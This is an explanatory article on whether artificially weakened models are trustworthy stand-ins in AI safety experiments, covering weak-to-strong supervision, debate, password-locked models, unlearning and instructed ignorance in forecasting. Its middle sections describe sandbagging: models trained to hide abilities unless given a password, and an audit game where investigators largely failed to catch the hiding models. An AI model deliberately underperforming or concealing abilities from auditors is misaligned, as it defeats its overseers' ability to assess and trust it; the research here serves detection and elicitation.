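# How trustworthy are artificially weakened models as stand-ins in safety experiments?

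## Why researchers weaken models, and what they assume when they do

An artificially weakened model is an AI model that researchers have deliberately made less capable so that they can measure it in place of someone or something else. AI safety researchers often do this because many of their questions concern a weak party that must check or teach a strong one, and the real parties are slow to work with or do not exist yet.

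For example, in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since they had no such system to test, they used a small language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and write text) in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong. The large model learned the task from those flawed labels and usually ended up more accurate than the small one.

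This is good news about human supervision only to the extent that a small model behaves like a person. Researchers measure the small model as a stand-in, or proxy, for a person, who is the target they want to learn about. The large model is also a proxy, for some later and stronger system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's announcement of the work, calls the arrangement "a simple analogy" and admits that important differences remain.

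The case for the substitution is mostly practical. Burns and colleagues point out that it works with any pair of models on any task, and that it gives results quickly because it needs no human participants. An experiment with human annotators can take weeks to set up.

Researchers still use this design, with newer models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak supervisor (the less able party whose judgements train or check the stronger one) write criticisms instead of labels, arguing that criticising is easier than judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate can help weak judges produce the rewards used to train stronger models. Models also check other models outside experiments, a practice that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes as "a default instrument of AI oversight". A small model used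 this way is not a stand-in, so its own mistakes are the ones that matter. The difficulty arises when researchers measure a weak model and then draw a conclusion about something else.

### Three kinds of target

A weakened model often stands in for a person who knows too little, or can do too little, for the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge would eventually be human, but in the experiment it was a language model, as strong as the debaters or weaker. Kenton and colleagues describe these models as "stand-ins for human judges". Their study took about 5 million model calls across nine tasks, which suggests one reason they did not run it with people.

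Researchers have run experiments with real participants on a smaller scale. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They did much better than the assistant alone, and much better than they had done unaided. Both papers study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

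In other experiments, the weakened model stands in for an AI system that truly lacks some knowledge or skill. For example, a researcher testing how well a model forecasts elections must wait, sometimes for years, to score its forecasts of future ones. Past elections are useless if the model read the results in training, and the most capable models tend to have the most recent training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the shortcut of telling a model to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023 and treating its forecasts as those of a model that never saw the outcome. The paper calls a model's behaviour under such an instruction "simulated ignorance", as opposed to true ignorance, which is its behaviour on matters that were never in its training data.

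The target may also be a system stronger than any now available. Researchers can't test such a system, so they measure contests among today's models and extrapolate. Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games, including debate and the party game Mafia. They gave each model a chess-style rating for its skill at overseeing or at evading oversight, then used curves to relate that rating to the model's general ability. Researchers can use these curves to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system that is stronger by a given amount.

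### Ways of making a model weaker

A model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the stage in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save partway through training. A prompt is the input that someone gives to the finished model, and it does not change the weights.

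| Way of weakening | What researchers do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller size | Build the model with fewer weights | Inside: the model has less room to store patterns |
| Less or filtered data | Cut the amount of training text, or remove chosen subjects | Inside: the weights never adjust to the missing text |
| Shorter training | Stop early, or take an early checkpoint | Inside: the weights stay in an unfinished state |
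| Compression | Delete some weights of a trained model, or store them with fewer digits | Inside: the weights become a rougher copy of the originals |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | Fine-tune a strong model on a weak model's answers | Inside: the weights shift, though the old ability may survive |
| Withheld information | Keep back a text that the other side can read | Outside: same weights, poorer input |
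| Instruction in the prompt | Tell a strong model to act weaker or to ignore something | Outside: same weights, an added request |

Researchers can use a smaller model or one that has had less training. *Pythia* (2023) is convenient for both because it is a family of language models trained on the same data in the same order. A researcher can compare a small model with a large one trained on the same text, or a model with its own earlier state. The family runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 144 intermediate checkpoints, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses filtered training data instead. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to imitate much weaker ones unless a password appeared in the prompt.

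How researchers weaken a model can change what they find. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In others, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was a less able model. When the article was hidden, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but the results were mixed when the only gap was in ability. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include reasoning and creativity as well as information, so an experiment that relies only on hidden articles could overstate how well debate works.

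Researchers also have to decide how weak the model should be. Writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Ansh notes that work on scalable oversight needs a weak model competent enough to follow basic instructions, while weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the gap between the weak and strong models is large. The supervisor in the OpenAI experiment could be as weak as GPT-2, a model from 2019, because it only had to provide labels. Kenton and colleagues used judges such as GPT-3.5. It is a little odd that models of such different strength should both represent a human facing a task beyond their ability.

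### Measuring the match

Researchers can compare a stand-in with its target using accuracy, loss and perplexity. Accuracy, the simplest, is the share of tasks a model gets right. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

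Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and eighty of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score grades probabilities directly. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result:

*B* = (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 or 0.

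A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Researchers average these scores over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information.

Forecasters with very different levels of confidence can have the same average Brier score. A model that answers every question with complete certainty and is right three times in four scores 0 on three questions and 1 on the fourth. Its average is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who is always in doubt.

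### The argument behind the experiments

Spelled out, the reasoning from a weakened model to its target goes roughly like this:

1. The stand-in and the target get the same share of tasks right (score agreement).
2. If their scores match, their errors match too: they fail on the same tasks and give the same wrong answers, beyond what chance would produce (error agreement).
3. If their scores match, so does their uncertainty: they are confident, doubtful or silent in the same places (uncertainty agreement).
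4. A pattern measured across weaker models continues at the strength of the target (trend agreement).
5. Therefore, what the experiment found also holds for the target.

Not every experiment depends on all four assumptions. A forecasting test with a pretended cutoff date doesn't extrapolate to stronger systems, so trend agreement hardly matters to it. The OpenAI experiment depends on all four if it is read as evidence about people supervising superhuman AI.

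Score agreement can be hard to check. The assumption is false if the stand-in does better or worse than the target on the task in the experiment, even if the two matched on some other test. A model that ties with a novice on a general exam may be far better than that novice at finding bugs in code. For some targets, there is also no score to compare. Nobody has measured how accurately people would label the work of a superhuman system, so researchers have to assume a figure.

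Equal scores leave the errors open. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, observe that two models with 50% accuracy may get completely different questions wrong. The opposite mistake is possible as well, because some overlap is luck. Take two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with no connection between their mistakes. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they coincide on 82% by chance alone. An older measure, error consistency, which Goel and colleagues build on, therefore counts only the excess:

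*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. If *c*<sub>obs</sub> were 0.91 for our two models, *k* would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues devised a version that counts them as disagreement.

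So error agreement is false if *k* is near zero, or if the stand-in and target get the same questions wrong in different ways. This matters a lot when one system learns from another. A strong model may be able to learn the task despite scattered mistakes in its labels, but it can learn a systematic mistake as if it were part of the task. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from the errors people will make as supervisors. One check they proposed was to have third-graders supervise the strongest models and see whether the results were similar.

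Two systems can also give the same answer with different confidence. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model assigns 99% probability to an option and another assigns it 51%, but a simple count of answers treats the two as identical. Uncertainty agreement fails if the stand-in is sure where the target would be unsure, or if it answers where the target would decline to answer. Many supervision schemes rely on uncertainty. Ansh suggests one in which a model learns only from the comparisons that a human rater felt confident about. A stand-in that was confident about different comparisons would pass on a different set, and perhaps a worse one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on how well calibrated the strong model can become, and poor calibration in the weak model is one of the limiting factors.

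Trend agreement is false if the pattern bends, stops or reverses between the strength of the models at hand and that of the target. The curves that Engels and colleagues fitted already bend. They are flat at the bottom, where a model is too weak to play the game at all, and flat again at the top, where more general ability no longer helps. Extrapolating from the slope in the middle would therefore give wrong predictions at both ends.

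Burns and colleagues give a more specific reason why a trend might not continue. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a superhuman student might reproduce its human teachers' mistakes. The large models in the OpenAI experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, which may have made it easier for them to outperform their supervisors. A training method could therefore pass every test on today's pairs of models and still fail with the first student that can imitate its teacher well.

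## The difference between lacking an ability and not showing it

A strong model trained to imitate a weak one may get the same share of tasks right as the weak one while remaining able to do much more. This is harmless if the experiment uses only the model's answers and the extra abilities never appear in them. But if the experiment also trains the model, or prompts it in unfamiliar ways, the old ability may come back partway through, and the researchers will then have measured a fairly strong model without knowing it.

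### Exhibiting, possessing and lacking

Greenblatt and colleagues offer informal definitions because they knew of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count as reasonable. In their example, the task is to translate single words from French to English. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. By these definitions, a model *lacks* an ability if no reasonable prompt brings it out.

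Greenblatt and colleagues call an ability *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know which prompts bring it out, so an ability can be hidden from an auditor but known to the developer. Abilities can also be hidden by accident. The researchers cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Anyone who tested those models with that introduction would have underestimated them.

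One successful prompt is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to prove that a model lacks one. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model can't write working programs. Unknown to her, the model writes good programs whenever a certain eight-word sentence appears before and after the problem, and otherwise writes programs like those of a much weaker model. If each word could be any of 10,000 common ones, there are 10<sup>32</sup> sentences to try. At a million a second, trying them all would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. She can't find the sentence by gradually improving her guesses either, because the programs need not get any better as her guesses get closer. All her prompts fail even though the model has the ability.

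Greenblatt and colleagues built models like this. Their usual sentence was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

The definitions don't cover abilities that only further training would bring out. A model could have all the relevant facts stored in its weights and still lack the ability under these definitions if no prompt can elicit them. This is a serious gap for a researcher who plans to train the model.

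### How to lock a model with a password

Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names two common methods: prompting a model that has not been trained to refuse requests, and fine-tuning a model on the task. It is hard to tell how well either method works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how much ability the model has. If a model is trained to show an ability only when given a password, researchers can measure the ability with the password, try to recover it without the password, and compare the results.

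For the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong programmer.
2. They fine-tuned the much smaller Pythia-1B on the strong programmer's solutions. Pythia-1B still wrote poor programs, but it now made a proper attempt at each problem, which it often hadn't done before.
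3. They had both models solve the same set of problems.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on both sets of solutions, adding the password to the problems that came with strong solutions.

The training set therefore has two parts. Writing *x* for a problem and *p* for the password, it is

*D* = {(*x*, weak answer to *x*)} ∪ {(*p* + *x* + *p*, strong answer to *x*)}

The problems are the same in both parts, so the model can tell which kind of answer to give only from the password. In 80% of the weak examples, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password around the problem, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game. Without these wrong passwords, the model might have learned to unlock for any odd text.

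They did this for four realistic tasks, and kept a separate set of problems for the attempts to unlock each model.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed to unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one, for most of the ability |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one, for most of the ability |
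| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Very few, but the model stays below its level with the password |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

In a fifth, toy task, very small models (18 million parameters) learned to apply a chain of simple functions to four numbers. The weak answers were computed as if half of the 32 functions did nothing.

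### What it took to unlock the ability

The researchers fine-tuned the locked model on a handful of demonstrations, each a problem with a good answer, and repeated each one many times. When the answer was a long text, one demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. Nobody learns to solve competition mathematics from one worked solution, so the demonstration must have switched the model from performing weakly to using an ability it already had.

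Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each demonstration is less informative and easier to memorise. That seems right, since a letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information, while a whole program shows a great deal about the standard of work expected.

Unlocking also spread to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers used 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, the other branches recovered fully. Training on programs helped with mathematics and vice versa, even in models with a different password for each subject, though the results for exam questions varied by subject. Locking had also spread to subjects that the researchers left out of the locking set. This counts in favour of the method, because a stand-in that is weak only on the exact tasks it trained on would be of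 little use.

The quality of the demonstrations matters a lot. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they were with the password. An auditor who has only poor demonstrations to train on would therefore underestimate the model, no matter how many there are.

The appendix also reports that on two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a few more of the *weak* answers slightly raised its accuracy. This is a problem for a stand-in, because training that should have kept the model weak let it show some of its old ability. The researchers found a robust remedy only for the exam questions.

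Reinforcement learning is an alternative when there are no good demonstrations. The model writes answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and then trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability on programs and on explaining mistakes if the imitated model was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, because an imitation of Pythia-1B hardly ever gets a competition problem right. If a model's chance of a right answer were one in a million, 32,000 attempts would have only about a 3% chance of including one, so the checker would probably have nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning made no progress with models locked to imitate a source of random text.

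The worse the imitated model, the harder the weakness seems to remove with this kind of training. This difficulty reflects how few good answers the checker receives, and it isn't evidence about whether the model has the ability.

One possible reason locked models unlock so easily is that fine-tuning changes only surface behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on the toy task by comparing small models that learned the task properly before being locked with others that were trained on the two-part set from the start and so had never been unlocked. Those locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but they did unlock, and the number of demonstrations was still small. It is uncertain whether a realistic language model would behave the same way, because the researchers did not try this, given the cost of training one from scratch.

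### Where the authors think the comparison breaks down

Greenblatt and colleagues meant their locked models to stand in for models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons, and they list three ways the two may differ. First, a locked model can follow a simple built-in rule that checks for the password and picks a standard of work. In a natural case, whether the ability appears may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Second, the weak answers came from a model that had been trained to imitate the strong one. They include a few good answers by luck, which reinforcement learning can build on, and a natural case might have none. Third, the strong behaviour had been trained specifically on the task being tested, so it was easy to bring out. A natural ability might be less salient and take more effort to bring out.

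The second and third differences suggest that real hidden abilities are harder to recover than the ones in these models. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they didn't try to protect the models against clever prompts, so the models are a poor test of prompting. They also didn't study cases where developers deliberately make a model resist fine-tuning.

So far we have considered locked models as stand-ins for models that hide an ability. The same facts count against using a locked model as a stand-in for a truly weak one, because its weakness is a rule about when to do good work, and a little training overturns that rule.

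Later researchers have tried to make the weakness go deeper. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, altered the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that fine-tuning still brought the abilities back, while steering, which pushes on a model's internal activity directly, failed on these models. Researchers were still using both kinds of locked model in November 2026. The locked model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), however, learned to give incorrect answers whenever the password is missing, rather than to imitate a weaker model. That may be fine for studying elicitation, but it would make a bad stand-in for a weak model, because random guessing among four options gets about a quarter of them right,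 and a model that gets none right must be able to identify the right option in order to avoid it.

### An audit that included honest models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models were hiding abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested what happens when investigators don't know. Taylor and colleagues describe the test, a game run with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, of which two hid abilities behind a password and three were honest. A blue team had to work out which models were hiding abilities, and on which tasks.

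Both hiding models came from Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the size of the models in the earlier study, and without their password they imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One, code-named Cedar, held back on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, did so only on a set of hacking exercises. The honest models came from other families and sizes. To keep the game fair, a hiding model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, and an honest model could not fall more than 5 points below the model it came from.

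In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try any prompt and examine internal activity, but they couldn't train anything. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few examples. They then classified two of the five correctly. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak.

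One of the honest models was effectively a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference. It was weak because it was small, but the blue team gave it a 95% chance of hiding something. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules rewarded firm verdicts. In the first phase, investigators also mistook an imitation of the small model for the real one.

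Training was much more informative. For each task, the team fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's hidden ability came back every time. The team ran out of time before trying this with Oak on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues did it after the game, and Oak improved by about 35 points. Oddly, the password improved Oak by only 13 points. Either the password released only part of the ability or the demonstration taught Oak something new, and we can't tell which from the totals.

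The honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models improved to nearly perfect play after a single demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had just seen.

### Imitated weakness and instructed weakness

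Before the main game, the two teams played a practice round that happened to compare two ways of producing weak behaviour. Both hiding models came from Llama-3.3-70B, but one was trained on answers from a model instructed to underperform and the other on answers from weaker models.

The instructions were to make mistakes that a slightly less capable programmer might plausibly make and to avoid anything suspicious. The resulting model still made errors that looked deliberate and weren't typical of beginners, such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no apparent reason or multiplying a value by 10. Taylor and colleagues concluded that underperformance learned from instructions was considerably easier to spot than underperformance copied from an actual weaker model. In the main game, the blue team found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar's answers.

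This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison rests on a few models and one blue team, and the two practice models also differed in how broadly they underperformed. But the result makes sense, because a model trained on real weak answers has thousands of examples of mistakes to learn from, while a model told to act weak has to invent mistakes from its own idea of a weaker programmer.

Answers that look weak may still differ from the target's. Taylor and colleagues print a reasoning-test question that asks how many musical instruments are in a list that also contains a couch and four chairs. Cedar gives the right answer, 11, with the password and answers 8 without it. The small model it imitates answers 6. The reasoning behind the two wrong answers is very similar, but the stricter measure of error agreement counts them as a disagreement. This is a single example from a test Cedar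 had never trained on, but it shows that an imitation can fool a careful reader without reproducing the target's errors.

Cedar's internal activity also differed. The blue team looked for signs of deception using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On many of the tasks, the probes gave Cedar higher scores than both the small model and Cedar with its password. An experiment that examines internal activity would therefore get different results from Cedar and the model it imitates, even if their answers were similar.

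### What unlearning leaves behind

Machine unlearning weakens a model by removing chosen knowledge after training. Researchers assemble a *forget set* of material to remove and a *retain set* of material to keep, then adjust the finished model. Keeping the unwanted material out of the training data would be cleaner, but it would mean repeating the stage of training that uses the most compute. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes forget-set material and is meant to preserve that activity on other material.

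It isn't always clear which weaker system an artificially weakened model should resemble. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates untraining, which should produce a model that was never trained on certain examples, from unlearning, which should produce one that never learned the concept behind them. These aims differ because a model that was never trained on a document may still be able to infer its contents from the rest of its training data. A researcher who wants a stand-in for someone with no knowledge of virology needs unlearning, and a method that achieves only untraining could leave the stand-in with too much knowledge.

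Early unlearning methods often suppressed knowledge without removing it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data brought back nearly all of the suppressed knowledge.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. If a model answers correctly after being retrained on the forgotten facts, the retraining may have recovered the old knowledge or simply taught it again. To rule out the second explanation, Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't help a model infer one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it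 on the remaining fifth. Any recovery on that fifth must therefore draw on information still in the weights. For every method they tried on knowledge from pretraining, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had left its other abilities mostly intact.

They also state what complete removal would mean. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the weights after training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

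*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the final weights would not be predictably different. This is a much stronger condition than failing to answer, and it is close to what we want from a stand-in for true ignorance.

Unlearning methods have since improved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same split to questions on cybersecurity. RMU lowered the model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Retraining on the other questions raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss. The most resistant combination of methods lowered accuracy to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to only 31.6%, recovering 18% of the loss. That combination also did almost no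 damage elsewhere, while RMU cut the model's score on a general exam from 65.1% to 52.8%, so a stand-in made with RMU would be weaker outside the target subject too.

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for the difference. A model's internal activity varies a lot along a few directions and only a little along many others. Older methods mostly change the model along the high-variance directions, and retraining reverses those changes first. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining undoes is roughly

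1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *cT* is 1, a direction with a variance of 3 recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.1 recovers by about 10%. The resistant methods aim for the low-variance directions. But notice that the formula tends to full recovery for every direction as *T* grows. The paper has a separate argument that an attacker still couldn't reconstruct the minor directions, because the training signals along them cancel out.

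Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, the forgotten material stayed forgotten through later training on harmless data. In *BLADE*, a new method did very well until the researchers retrained the model on the forget set for a single pass, which hurt its results. That test is harsher, but it may have simply taught the model the material again. *BLADE* also relies partly on TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that the model first learns through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look more robust on that kind of knowledge than on knowledge from pretraining, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to pretrained knowledge.

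### Is a weakness real if brief training does not remove it?

When choosing a stand-in, training the model briefly and checking whether the ability comes back is not enough to tell whether the model lacked it. The model may have learned the ability anew during the training, or it may still have an ability that the training failed to bring out.

When an ability comes back after training, the password studies suggest it was there all along, since one demonstration was often enough and could hardly have taught the whole skill. But the honest models in the audit also improved, some by 10 points, and they weren't hiding anything in the intended sense. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes one common cause of such gains. Many tasks require a particular format, which a model picks up quickly, so its score jumps although it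 has learned nothing about the subject. Another cause appeared in noughts and crosses, where the demonstration contained the solution. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a gain after training doesn't by itself show whether the ability is new.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because a failed attempt at training, like a failed prompt, rules out only that attempt. Reinforcement learning failed to unlock models that imitated a very poor model, although they had been built to have the ability. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, but one demonstration of the right task raised it by about 35 points. The blue team also trained models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in earlier studies but recovered nothing here. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the usual retraining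 methods mostly failed to bring back categories that image classifiers had unlearned, while a different method, also brief, succeeded on the same models.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes scoring unlearning methods by how fast the ability returns. The main objection, which Deeb and Roger had already raised, is that there is no reliable baseline for judging whether recovery in, say, 200 steps is fast or slow. Some methods are also designed to make fine-tuning slower, so they could score well without removing anything.

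The obvious baseline is a model that never had the ability, given the same further training, when researchers can make one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained a model without the forgotten data, then taught that data to it and to several unlearned models. The standard unlearned models recovered rapidly. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but not to the pace of the model that had never seen the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same baseline with harmless training data. Such data tends to restore forgotten content in an unlearned model, but ideally should not produce that content in a model that never saw it.

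Donoway and colleagues offer a more general measure of how much a model had to learn. As the model works through *n* training examples, add up its loss on each one just before it trains on it. Then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on *n* new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> − *n* · *L*<sub>test</sub>

The result, excess description length, is roughly the amount of useful information the model took from the examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end at 1. The first gets there after one example, with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 1, so its excess is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. The second improves evenly over twenty examples, averaging 3 bits, so its excess is 60 − 20 = 40 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had ten times as much to learn, so the first probably had the ability already.

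Experiments are consistent with this distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

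The measure depends on the training method, so two figures are comparable only if the method was the same. It gives no information about an ability that the training never reached, as with Oak and the unrelated tasks. It also comes in degrees, with no obvious line between an ability that a model has and one that it would learn quickly. The lack of a clear line may be due to the nature of abilities rather than a fault in the measure. Someone who used to speak French and someone who speaks fluent Italian will both pick up French quickly, and it would be strange to insist on classing their ignorance as either real or fake.

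Researchers choosing a stand-in learn more from comparing it with another weak model than from judging it on its own. If the experiment will train the stand-in, they can first give the same training to a model that is weak because it is small or never saw the material, and check whether the two gain by similar amounts. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems from a single demonstration, so a 10-point gain by a locked model on those problems would not be evidence that it had an ability it wasn't showing.

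## Telling a strong model to act weaker

The easiest way to weaken a model is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only what was known before 2023" or "answer as an average fourth-grade student." The researcher can run the experiment the same day. Because this method needs no training, it also works on commercial models whose weights the researcher can't access.

The instruction changes what the model writes, but everything the model learned about 2023 is still in its weights and can affect its answers. To act weaker convincingly, the model would have to keep that knowledge from influencing its answer and work out what someone without it would say. The second task requires a different kind of knowledge. An adult who adds fractions easily may not know how a nine-year-old is likely to get the sum wrong. Experiments on forecasting mostly test the first task, and experiments on simulated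 pupils mostly test the second.

### Forecasting events the model has already read about

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training data ends. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues used these dates to compare simulated ignorance with true ignorance. They gave nine models, with cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2025, 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest cutoff, so their outcomes were probably in every model's training data. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so their outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

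The researchers gave the instruction with the 2023 cutoff for both groups of questions, so the ignorance was simulated in the first group and real in the second. If the instruction works, the models should do equally well on both. The test is the difference between the average Brier scores:

gap = *B*<sub>after</sub> − *B*<sub>before</sub>

A gap near zero means the instruction worked. A large positive gap means the models forecast suspiciously well on events they should have ignored.

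Without the instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier events and 0.24 on the later ones, a gap of 0.13. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.064 for the other six. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the remaining gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

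The gap is almost certainly 0.13 before the instruction and 0.07 after it, although one table in the paper presents 0.13 as a gap under the instruction. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.11 as the score of models with no instruction, and the gaps of 0.086 and 0.064 average about 0.07 across the nine models, roughly half of 0.13.

A gap of 0.07 is large here. A score of 0.24 on truly unknown events is barely better than the 0.25 of a forecaster with no information. If the instruction barely changed that score, the models would have scored about 0.17 on the events they were told to ignore. A researcher who tested them only on those events would conclude that they were fairly good forecasters.

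The leak also depended on the subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of elections and wars more deeply because these events get so much coverage. They didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible. In a forecasting experiment about company results, an instructed model might come close to true ignorance. But researchers couldn't know this in advance without a set of truly unknown events for comparison, and if they had such a set, they could use it for the experiment instead.

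Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the leak. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for anything people could only have known after the cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the other models'. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. The reasoning models had the larger gap even though slightly more of their texts passed the check.

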